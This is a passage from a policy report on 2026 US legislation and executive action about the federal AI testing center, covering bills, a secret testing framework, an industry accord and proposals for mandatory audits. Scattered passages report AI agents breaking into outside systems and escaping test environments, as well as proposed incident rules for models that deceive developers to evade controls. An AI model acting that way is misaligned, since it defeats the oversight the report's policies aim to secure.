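Whitesides's amendment is the most important of these because researchers think AI systems that can improve other AI systems without people are one of the main ways humans could lose control of AI. Biden's 2024 instructions had named a similar capability. With all three amendments, staff who wanted to test for loss of control would have a much better argument than they have under Lutnick's list. They would still have to make that argument, because Congress would have named factors that contribute to loss of control but not loss of control itself. Less than four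 weeks after the markup, Obernolte cited a "loss of control" at OpenAI as a reason his bill was urgent.

### Why the money stayed at $20 million

The committee approved the bill 29 to 0. Lofgren called it "critical legislation" in her *Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026). Nobody at the markup seems to have defended the $20 million. Obernolte called it "insufficient" before withdrawing his $100 million amendment. Babin went further in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, saying that funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments."

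The two Republicans gave different reasons for not changing the number. Obernolte said the right number would be clearer once the bill was ready for the House floor. Babin said the committee should authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill."

Babin's explanation is more convincing. Uncertainty about the right number is a poor reason to keep a number that everybody thinks is wrong, and Obernolte's own draft of the Great American AI Act had included $100 million a year three weeks earlier. Babin was probably worried about Republicans outside the committee who might vote for a small office but against a large one. If so, the unanimous vote is weaker evidence of support for the center than it appears, because the committee had put off the question most likely to divide Republicans.

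Two other withdrawn amendments dealt with resources. Obernolte proposed lifting the cap on specially paid experts, then withdrew the amendment, again saying that the right number wasn't clear. Lofgren proposed authorizing money for the "reimbursement of loans." The committee's record doesn't identify the loans, but they are most likely the center's money from the Technology Modernization Fund. If the center has to repay that money, part of the $20 million could pay for work it has already done.

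### The Great American AI Act and the fight over state laws

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much bigger proposal on 4 June, two days after President Trump signed his order on reviewing frontier models. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* was a 269-page discussion draft with two more sponsors from each party, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

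This draft was the year's most favorable proposal for the center. It would give the center $300 million over three years and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal limits, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Hujber, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, listed duties much like those in H.R. 9363, including security standards, evaluations of AI systems and monitoring of AI progress. All of the center's information about American models now comes from companies that chose to share it, but the draft would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the center. They would also have to write plans for handling risks before releasing new models.

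In exchange, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing their own rules on how companies develop AI models. Overriding state laws with a federal law in this way is called preemption. Its supporters argue that a developer can't train one model to satisfy 50 different legislatures. *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, described the draft as a single national baseline for developing frontier models that would largely leave states in charge of how people deploy and use AI.

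Opponents considered the draft a bad trade. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. She also said it would trade away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection "for nothing in return." That second claim is overstated, because most such laws deal with how companies use AI, which the draft would largely leave to the states, and the draft would make incident reports mandatory. Her first point is stronger, because states have been the main source of binding rules for frontier developers and a three-year pause is long when models change every few months.

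One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that labor groups joined safety advocates in opposing preemption, that Democrats in Congress also criticized it, and that Republicans worried about regulation's effect on innovation.

Very little of this criticism was about the center. Preemption of state laws divided people who otherwise agreed. In February, for example, Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the advocacy group the Alliance for Secure AI, endorsed the Senate bill, which would codify the center and leave state laws alone. In June he said he appreciated the House draft's bipartisan effort but thought that "the states should continue to lead on AI protections."

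H.R. 9363 separated the center from that fight two weeks later. Trahan told InsideLowell, in *House Panel Approves Key Trahan AI Priorities*, that she was "especially proud of the CAISI bill." On 23 July, Obernolte and others turned the draft's rules for developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The separation made the center's bill easier to pass, but the center lost the incident reports and four-fifths of the proposed money.

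H.R. 9363 still restricts states in one small way. Its bar on using shared information also applies to them, so a state regulator couldn't act against a developer based on what the developer had told the center, even if the developer had agreed to make that information public. The regulator could, however, conduct its own investigation.

### The Senate bill and Lieu's bill

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced the *Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952) on 26 February. It closely follows their 2024 bill. According to the legislative tracker Congress.wiki, it would create the center, a consortium and a seven-year program of AI testbeds, and would extend NIST's power to hire technical experts through 2035. The bill also provides for public datasets and prize competitions. The tracker's summary gives no authorized funding amount for the center, and the tracker listed no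 progress after the day of introduction.

Five organizations endorsed the bill in a document from Senator Young's office: the software trade association SIIA, the Center for Data Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the nonprofit SeedAI. Only SIIA and SeedAI mentioned the center by name. The others praised the bill's standards, testbeds, datasets and partnerships. The bill's breadth helps it attract supporters, but a senator could also trade the center away in a negotiation and still deliver most of what the endorsers asked for.

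Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) is broader still. The House text has six titles, with sections on deepfakes, whistleblowers, small businesses and a tax credit for training workers in cybersecurity. Its section on the center is largely Obernolte's 2024 bill with a new name. It has the same $10 million for one year, six-year expiry and bar on using shared information to regulate. It also has the same weakness, which is that testing is optional.

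Lieu's bill, however, has the best wording on the scope of research among the bills with published text on that point. It would require the center to support work on safety risks "across several timescales, including demonstrable safety risks." Demonstrable risks are only one example in this wording, unlike in Lutnick's mandate, so research on risks that nobody can yet demonstrate would clearly be allowed. The bill also keeps "safety" among the center's purposes and, like the 2024 bill, extends red-teaming to unexpected behavior by the system itself.

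Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the bill and credited its ideas to both Lieu and Obernolte. But its president, Brad Carson, warned that the bill was "not a justification for the preemption of state laws." He said the White House and the technology industry were lobbying hard to replace state laws with voluntary commitments, and that a national framework should begin with mandatory testing. None of the four proposals would require a company to give the center a model to test.

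### After the committee vote

Lofgren hoped that the House would take up the committee's AI bills before the end of the Congress. The bill tracker Modern Action lists the 29-to-0 vote as the latest action on H.R. 9363. Pressure for some kind of law grew over the summer. In September, after autonomous agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to act on AI oversight (Camden, 2026, *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks*).

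The annual defense bill was again the most promising vehicle for the center's bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone tried to attach the center's bill to either version. Spending legislation was a less natural place for it. In June, one sponsor of the Great American AI Act had spoken of "securing additional funding" for the center through appropriations (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). By early December, the increase hadn't arrived, and Congress still hadn't finished the full-year bill that funds NIST.

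As of early December, no law established the center. Any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will expire, as the two earlier bills did in 2025.

### Would the clauses have changed anything in 2026?

Under H.R. 9363, the Secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal, so the bill would not have helped Collin Burns or Chris Fall. The Secretary would not have to tell Congress why a director had left. The bill requires the first appointment within three months of enactment but sets no deadline for replacing later directors, so the long vacancy after Fall's resignation would still have been legal. Lieu's bill avoids the problem by making NIST's director, or a designee, the head of the center. The center has had roughly that arrangement since July, but it leaves the job to someone who also has an agency to run.

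The clause on publication is slightly stronger than it looks because it leaves the decision to the director. If a White House official ordered the center to stop publishing, the director could cite the law and refuse. But the Secretary could then replace the director, and the next one could decide that publication wasn't "appropriate." To prevent something like the June halt, Congress would have to write that the center "shall" publish a version of its findings by some deadline, with an exception for classified or dangerous details.

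The committee changed the text to send the center's publications through NIST's own review. This gave the center a scientific process to cite against political interference, though any extra review can also cause delay. The committee also removed the draft's only firm duty to publish, which applied to standards and guidelines.

Lieu's bill would instead let staff, outside researchers and members of the public report violations of NIST's scientific integrity policies confidentially and anonymously. Those policies come from a 2007 law meant to keep agencies from suppressing research results. They were already in place when officials halted the center's reports, so they aren't enough alone. But a protected way to complain might have brought the halt to Congress's attention with better evidence than unnamed sources in a newspaper.

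The director's seat in White House processes would have made the most difference. President Trump's June order had other agencies develop classified hacking tests without the center. That looks like an interagency process on AI policy, in which the White House would have had to include the center's director. The same argument would apply to Gold Eagle, the White House's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. But the director would not have been in charge, and the other agencies could have ignored the director's advice.

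The clause would have been less useful when Lutnick ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and Fable. That decision was largely informal, and no statute can require officials to invite someone to a phone call. The order came from the Commerce Department, so the White House may not have "convened" anything in the legal sense. But the director's right to write directly to the National Security Council might have mattered. Fall apparently had a briefing on what the model could do, and he could have sent the center's findings to the council without asking Lutnick first.

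In the same case, the bar on regulation might have left the government freer to act on a competitor's warning than on Anthropic's own disclosure to the center, which the sponsors probably didn't intend. If the department's worry had come from information that Anthropic gave the center, Anthropic could have argued that the government was illegally using that information to regulate the company. The bar wouldn't have applied if the worry had come from Amazon or anyone else.

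The bill would most reliably protect the center from being abolished, which hasn't happened. Until the section expired, no president could abolish the center or change its legal name without Congress. The administration could still leave the director's job empty, publish nothing and request no money. The Secretary would at least have to report each year to two committees on the center's budget, staffing and goals, though the committees would decide whether to respond.

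## White House direction and the second renaming, May to December 2026

While Congress debated bills to make the center permanent, the White House built a second system for testing frontier models and put other agencies in charge of it. President Trump planned to sign the executive order creating this system in May but withdrew it amid concerns that it could hinder American competitiveness, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed it on 2 June with few changes.

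*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) described the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identified two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and Trump settled on 30. He also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

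The shorter window partly addresses the worry about competitiveness, because a developer whose model is waiting can lose customers to a rival whose model isn't. It also limits testers, who can easily run automated hacking tests in 30 days but probably can't complete a controlled study of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work.

### Who does what under the June order

Executive Order 14409 gave the agencies 30 or 60 days for most tasks. The table shows the tasks most closely related to testing, based on the text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

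| Task | In charge | Officials to consult | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build classified tests of models' hacking abilities | Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA | White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the President's science adviser, Commerce (through NIST's director) | 1 August |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | NSA's director | National cyber director, science adviser, CISA's director, others in the Pentagon | 1 August |
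| Design a voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, NSA and CISA | White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), science adviser, Commerce (through NIST's director) | 1 August |
| Form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | National cyber director, NSA, CISA | 2 July |

A company training a model that seems unusually good at hacking can ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with other trusted partners, which the company and the government choose together. These partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can then use the model to strengthen their defenses before attackers can get it. After that, the company decides when to release the model publicly.

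The 30 days are a maximum with no minimum, so a company could offer two days and still be taking part. The period is measured to the date when partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. A model that a company uses only internally has no such date. The company could still ask for a ruling on it, but nothing in the order would prompt it to.

Trump's main aim was to give defenders a head start rather than to find out whether a model is safe. The classified tests cover only "advanced cyber capabilities." A model that could teach a beginner to grow a dangerous pathogen, or that was good at deceiving its operators, would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The lead agencies could add other tests, but Trump did not ask for them in the order.

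The order doesn't mention CAISI. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) listed NIST among the agencies that would establish the classified tests, but the order only requires the lead agencies to consult NIST's director. The NSA's director handles the most important step, setting the threshold, and doesn't have to consult anyone at Commerce. After Chris Fall resigned on 20 July, NIST's director also served as CAISI's acting head, so for the last 12 days before the deadline, the person running CAISI was someone the lead agencies had to consult as NIST's director.

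Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's 2025 mandate has the center lead unclassified tests, and Trump's order gives classified tests to other agencies. The work overlaps in practice, because the center is best at testing hacking and its May agreements with developers allowed it to work in classified settings. The order lets the lead agencies coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate," so they could use the center's staff and benchmarks or build their own from scratch.

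The center had already tested unreleased models under Trump before he issued the AI cybersecurity order, and had announced this on a web page that it removed within days. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, wrongly called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment.

### How voluntary was it?

Ropes & Gray also described the order as "voluntary in form," and others shared its doubt that the order was voluntary in practice. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote that "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." Breaking Defense (2026), which quoted Koopman, agreed that developers couldn't opt out of the NSA's oversight, and the agency might not even tell them the results.

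This is right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. It's less convincing for unreleased models, because the NSA can't run a model on a company's own servers unless the company cooperates. The label also has few consequences by itself, since Trump attached no restriction to it and wrote that nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

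But the disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models. A later clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick used that power to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Mythos and Fable. A developer considering whether to refuse the voluntary process has to consider what other action the government could take against the company. The NSA's label could make such action more likely, since an official who wanted to restrict a model could cite the label as evidence of danger.

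The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A company that thought the NSA had mislabeled its model, or that a partner had leaked it, would have to sue under another law.

### A finished framework that outsiders couldn't read

On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that officials were discussing standards with AI companies for releasing advanced models, building on the June order. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework was nearly finished by the end of July, but that nobody outside the talks knew exactly how the review would work, which models would count as frontier models or whether the process was really voluntary.

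The announcement didn't answer those questions. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that an official had confirmed the framework was final. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework had met its 1 August deadline, but that the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the test metrics were also secret. The secrecy was more awkward because rogue AI agents had breached companies only weeks earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

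CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for its release. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Stan argued that secrecy helps the established companies. A developer that knows the rules can plan a release around them. A small company preparing an open-weight model can't tell whether its model is likely to cross the threshold, or what to do if it does.

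The government has good reasons to keep the tests secret. If the NSA published its tasks and threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn which attacks worry the agency most. Those reasons apply much less to the procedure, because explaining whom to contact, how long a review takes and how the government protects a company's model wouldn't help a hacker. Trump's order seems to reflect this difference, since it describes the benchmarking process as classified and the framework only as voluntary.

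The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration's Office of the National Cyber Director later declined by letter to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There is no sign that the White House had published the framework by early December.

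The order is public, but the rules for carrying it out are not, so outsiders cannot check whether the final framework kept the 30-day limit, covered risks other than hacking, or gave the center a role.

### The September accord

On 29 September Trump met the heads of AI companies at the White House, and six companies signed a safety accord with him. The accord calls for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* listed Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting.

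The accord is about how companies supervise themselves, whereas the June framework is about giving the government and its chosen partners an early look at models that are good at hacking. The accord also includes Meta, which had no testing agreement with the center in May.

The signatories called for both internal and external auditing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and that the public needed to be confident the technology worked as intended. An outside audit could help build that confidence, but its value depends partly on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether anyone publishes the findings. An audit can technically count as independent even if the company controls all three.

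Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reported that the accord was voluntary but "morally binding" and left room for federal legislation later. Courts don't enforce moral obligations, so for now the pressure on companies comes from publicity and the administration's other powers. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

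IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026) reports that Trump, when asked whether the participants thought no guardrails or regulation were necessary, replied that "there should be tremendous self-regulation." He added that the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing. They can prosecute someone who uses a model to break into a bank, but they would usually act only after the damage was done, and a company whose model behaves dangerously by accident may not have committed a crime.

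Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." More than a month later, the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, the Associated Press reported in a story that ABC News carried.

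No public account of the accord describes a monitoring role for the center, although it is an obvious choice for one. Its staff know how to test safeguards, already have agreements with several of the signatories, and don't depend on the companies for income.

### From CAISI to CAISSI

Trump signed the renaming order the same day, separately from the accord. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the order made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term and directed agencies to use "SI" in official documents and communications. Trump thought "artificial" was the wrong word. "This is extreme intelligence. It's superior intelligence," he said, according to IANS.

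Researchers usually use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. Some experts consider the government's use of the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). This matters a little more for a testing office than for most agencies, because its job is to describe precisely what models can do. If somebody read "SI systems" in the researchers' sense, the center's mission might not cover any model it has tested. Nobody seems to read it that way, and the center still uses the new term for ordinary models.

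The mission didn't change. NIST lists the same six tasks for CAISSI, in the same order, that Lutnick gave CAISI in June 2025. They still focus on "demonstrable risks" and omit loss of control, even though rogue agents had become one of the government's main concerns about AI.

Whoever edited the page seems to have replaced "AI" with "SI" and changed little else. The list of partner agencies still includes the "Department of Defense," which Trump called the Department of War in his June order. The news section still labels the GLM-5.2 report a "CAISI Assessment," using the center's old name. The mission does not mention covered frontier models, the voluntary framework or the accord, so a reader could not tell from it that the White House had rearranged federal AI testing since 2025.

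A president can tell agencies what to call a technology, but the laws that support NIST's work on AI still refer to artificial intelligence because an executive order can't change a statute. If Congress passed Obernolte's bill as the House committee approved it, the center would get its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On Sunday 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on his social media platform. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) described it as a task force to coordinate the administration's approach to AI. According to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), it would coordinate federal efforts to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence," and to protect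 Americans' interests. It would also manage the government's dealings with industry and public groups, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

By October, Treasury, the NSA, CISA, Commerce and several White House offices had some role in deciding how the government handled frontier models. In June, Commerce had restricted Anthropic's models before the center held its technical meetings with the company. A coordinator could prevent a repeat by making sure that officials saw test results before they acted.

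But the Force's job overlaps with the center's. Lutnick made the center the "primary point of contact" for industry on testing and research involving commercial AI. A company could still go to the center to discuss a test, but one that wants to know whether it can release a model without trouble would probably rather talk to the Force, which would leave the center out of the important conversations.

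A 31 December deadline for developers to hire outside auditors is unconfirmed, and ABC News's report on the Force does not mention one. If the date is real, a company would have only about three months from the accord to choose an auditor, agree on what the auditor could see and arrange to protect its model from theft during the audit. Signing a contract by then would be easier than finishing a serious audit. The auditors would also need accepted methods. The center's draft guides on benchmarks and on measuring uplift cover much of what an auditor would need to know about testing, but they contain little on judging a company's management.

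In its statement to the Associated Press, the White House also said Trump had commissioned his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to write a report on AI risks. The report could cover the longer-term hazards that the center's mandate discourages it from studying. The council would still need evidence, and the center holds some of the best on unreleased models.

### Reporting to the White House

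In October Reuters reported that officials from the center were moving to the White House. On 8 November the Associated Press gave a more limited account, in which two former government officials said the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two sources, who knew about the continuing discussions, asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The story didn't name the office, so it is unclear whether it was the Super Intelligence Force.

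Critics feared the White House would politicize decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and might alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, hoped the government would leave such policy to "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts."

The center never had much formal independence. It is part of NIST, although the Associated Press called it an "independent division of the Commerce Department," and no law protects its director. White House officials had already halted its public reports in June, when they had no special reporting line to it. The new arrangement therefore gives the White House less additional power than the headline suggests.

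The informality is a more serious problem. A White House aide could suggest in a meeting that the center drop a finding, and there might be no document of it. An order from the Commerce Secretary would at least come through a chain of command, and Congress would know whom to question. Staff might also soften their conclusions before anyone asks, which would be even harder to detect.

The arrangement could also make companies less willing to cooperate with testing, which is voluntary. After its long fight with the administration, Anthropic might reasonably hesitate to show its worst weaknesses to testers who report, even informally, to the same White House. OpenAI or Google might worry about ending up in a similar fight.

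Supporters think moving the center closer to Trump could make it more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Greater prominence is plausible, because a tester in the White House could bring test results into a decision that would otherwise be based on a phone call from a competitor.

The prospect of more money is a weaker argument for the new arrangement. Trump asked for a larger budget in April, months before the arrangement began, and Congress hadn't provided it by early December. A White House that cared more about the center could push harder in the budget talks, but Congress would still have to agree. Preparing briefings for senior officials also takes time, and an office this small can't lend many people to the White House without testing fewer models.

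For now the critics have better evidence, because the White House has once stopped the center from publishing and the extra money hasn't arrived. This could change if the center published an unwelcome result about an American model, or if the administration visibly changed a decision because of the center's tests.

### Do models now wait for government approval?

Companies do not legally need federal approval to release an AI model. In June, Trump explicitly declined to create a licensing system. The accord is voluntary, and the center has no power to block a release. A company can release a model before the government finishes testing it.

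The practice is less clear. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 in June after discussions with the administration, and Anthropic had to turn off Mythos and Fable within hours of Commerce's order. After that, any developer with a similarly powerful model would have strong reason to ask officials for their views before releasing it. A company that waits for their answer, and changes its plans if they object, has in effect asked for permission, even if the framework uses a different term.

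Both cases happened before the framework was finished, so they don't show how it works. The White House hasn't published a list of covered models or said when companies began using the process, so outsiders can't tell how many models have gone through it, whether officials used the full 30 days or whether any company released a model over their objections. Regular consultation on the most powerful American models seems likely, but a general rule that they must wait for approval seems unlikely on the public evidence.

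The Associated Press compared AI with cars, which the government crash-tests, publishing the results and setting national safety standards. Like AI developers, carmakers don't wait for approval. They certify that their own cars meet the standards, and the government can order a recall if they're wrong. But car standards are public and apply to every manufacturer, so a company knows in advance what it has to do. An AI developer negotiating a release in late 2026 faced a secret framework and a morally binding accord, and knew what had happened to Anthropic.

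## Proposals to turn testing into regulation or move it elsewhere

H.R. 9363, the House bill to make the center permanent, would not require any company to hand over a model. By late 2026 several members of Congress thought a permanent center without that power would be too weak, and they wrote bills to make testing compulsory.

### Why a voluntary tester no longer seemed enough

Under voluntary testing, a company can withhold a model or ignore the results. A legal duty to submit models would prevent withholding, but companies could still ignore the results unless someone had the power to delay a release.

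Both weaknesses became clearer in September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts AI companies' disclosures that agents had broken into more outside systems during tests, including government websites. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, but either company could go back on these commitments. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier that month, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

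Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, responded in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he liked the idea of independent monitors working inside AI companies, which some in the industry supported, but thought only legislation could make every company accept them. Representative Sara Jacobs, also a California Democrat, objected that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments. She wanted a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise," according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

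### SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER

Three bills took shape within two weeks. The table relies mainly on the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for the news site Transformer.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Schiff | Trahan |
| Latest step | Draft text released 2 December | Introduced 3 December | Summary released 19 November |
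| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Condition for release | Model meets federal safety standards | Government approves the model | No binding federal safety standard |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary | New Commerce regulator, by refusing approval | Federal government; in the July version, the Commerce Secretary |
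| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

An independent verification organization is a private auditor, licensed or approved by government, that checks a developer's models or safety practices.

The SAFE AI Act would change federal testing the most. It would have evaluators test a model before the developer releases it or uses it internally. The White House's June framework has no equivalent for models used only inside a company. The sponsors also want incident reports, civil penalties and a rule that would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

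SAFE would also let the center limit how fast AI improves. The center could make a developer set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities," or on the inputs used to build a model, which might mean computing power. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Such research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor without people.

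A limit on the growth of capabilities would be hard to enforce with today's tests. The center's estimates of how far China trails may already have shifted with its choice of tests. A developer accused of exceeding its limit could argue that its measured capabilities rose only because the tests changed. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but a developer could still improve quickly by finding a more efficient training method.

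Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the bill became law in January 2027, routine testing would start in the middle of 2028. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that some people expect recursive self-improvement as early as summer 2027. If they're right, the power to issue emergency orders would be the only part of the bill in effect by then.

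Some delay is hard to avoid because the government doesn't have enough evaluators. Placing ten at each of six developers would cost about $27 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate of $456,000 per person, which is the entire budget the President requested for the center in 2027. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with the one or two developers whose models worry it most.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. This overstates how settled current practice is, since nobody has shown that developers always wait for permission before releasing a frontier model.

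Licensing also changes the effect of a staff shortage. A slow regulator holds up every model, including harmless ones, if developers need its approval, but lets dangerous models through if the government has to step in to block a release. Schiff would have private auditors do the testing, which reduces the staffing problem, but government staff would still have to understand the auditors' reports well enough to reject a model.

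Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and has changed the most. She and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July as a bipartisan bill that would have blocked some state laws on frontier AI. In November she released a summary of a new version that sets a federal minimum, lets states go further, and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

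The more detailed July version would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, receive incident reports and license auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including the minimum contents of developers' risk plans and the terms for licensing auditors. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend a model, even one used only inside the company.

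That version of FRONTIER also listed loss of control, the risk that Lutnick's 2025 mandate had dropped, among its "critical safety incidents." Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a planned test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Companies would have to report any such incident they saw. The center's October guidance covers similar incidents but only advises companies to notify the government.

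The bill's weak point was the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the bill created this office in a single line of its definitions. An official with no existing staff would have had six months to write rules for an industry that employs most of the experts.

### Licensing the auditors

FRONTIER's auditing system came from the *Great American AI Act* draft that Obernolte and Trahan had released in June. Under their plan, licensed auditors would monitor risk continuously and report to the center at least twice a year, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. If an auditor found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The center would set standards for the people doing the tests,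 a role that Bullock (2026) called quasi-regulatory in *Congress Should Do Something*. He thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that it would do more harm than good because it would override state laws.

The same opinion article argued against simply paying the center to run the tests, because the tests don't exist yet. Testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have done enough to call it safe. On this view, a competitive market would develop the science of testing faster than a government office. Small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce now do much of the strongest independent work with whatever access they can negotiate, and a license could give them a right to that access.

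The Foundation for American Innovation made a similar case for the July version of FRONTIER. Under that version, licensed auditors would judge whether a very large developer's risk plan was good enough, and large developers would need an auditor to certify that they were following their own plans. Commerce would set the licensing criteria and step in only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

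The main argument against private assessment is that there are very few companies to audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated copy of an OpenAI policy blueprint, points out that private assessors would have to start from scratch. With roughly five frontier laboratories, it says, a government-run assessment "could be faster and more independent." It adds that a requirement to pass a test before release is only as strong as the center's ability to keep up with releases.

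The institute has the better argument on hacking and weapons tests, because private auditors would need secret knowledge that the government already has. The market argument is stronger for judging how a company manages risk, because the center has published little on this and accounting or security firms have more experience. A sensible law might use both approaches, but none of the three bills appears to divide the work this way.

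Anthropic's draft bill shows what can go wrong with private auditing. Politico published the draft on 16 October, after the company had circulated it in Congress. The bill would require outside evaluators to register with Commerce and assess developers periodically. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell Commerce.

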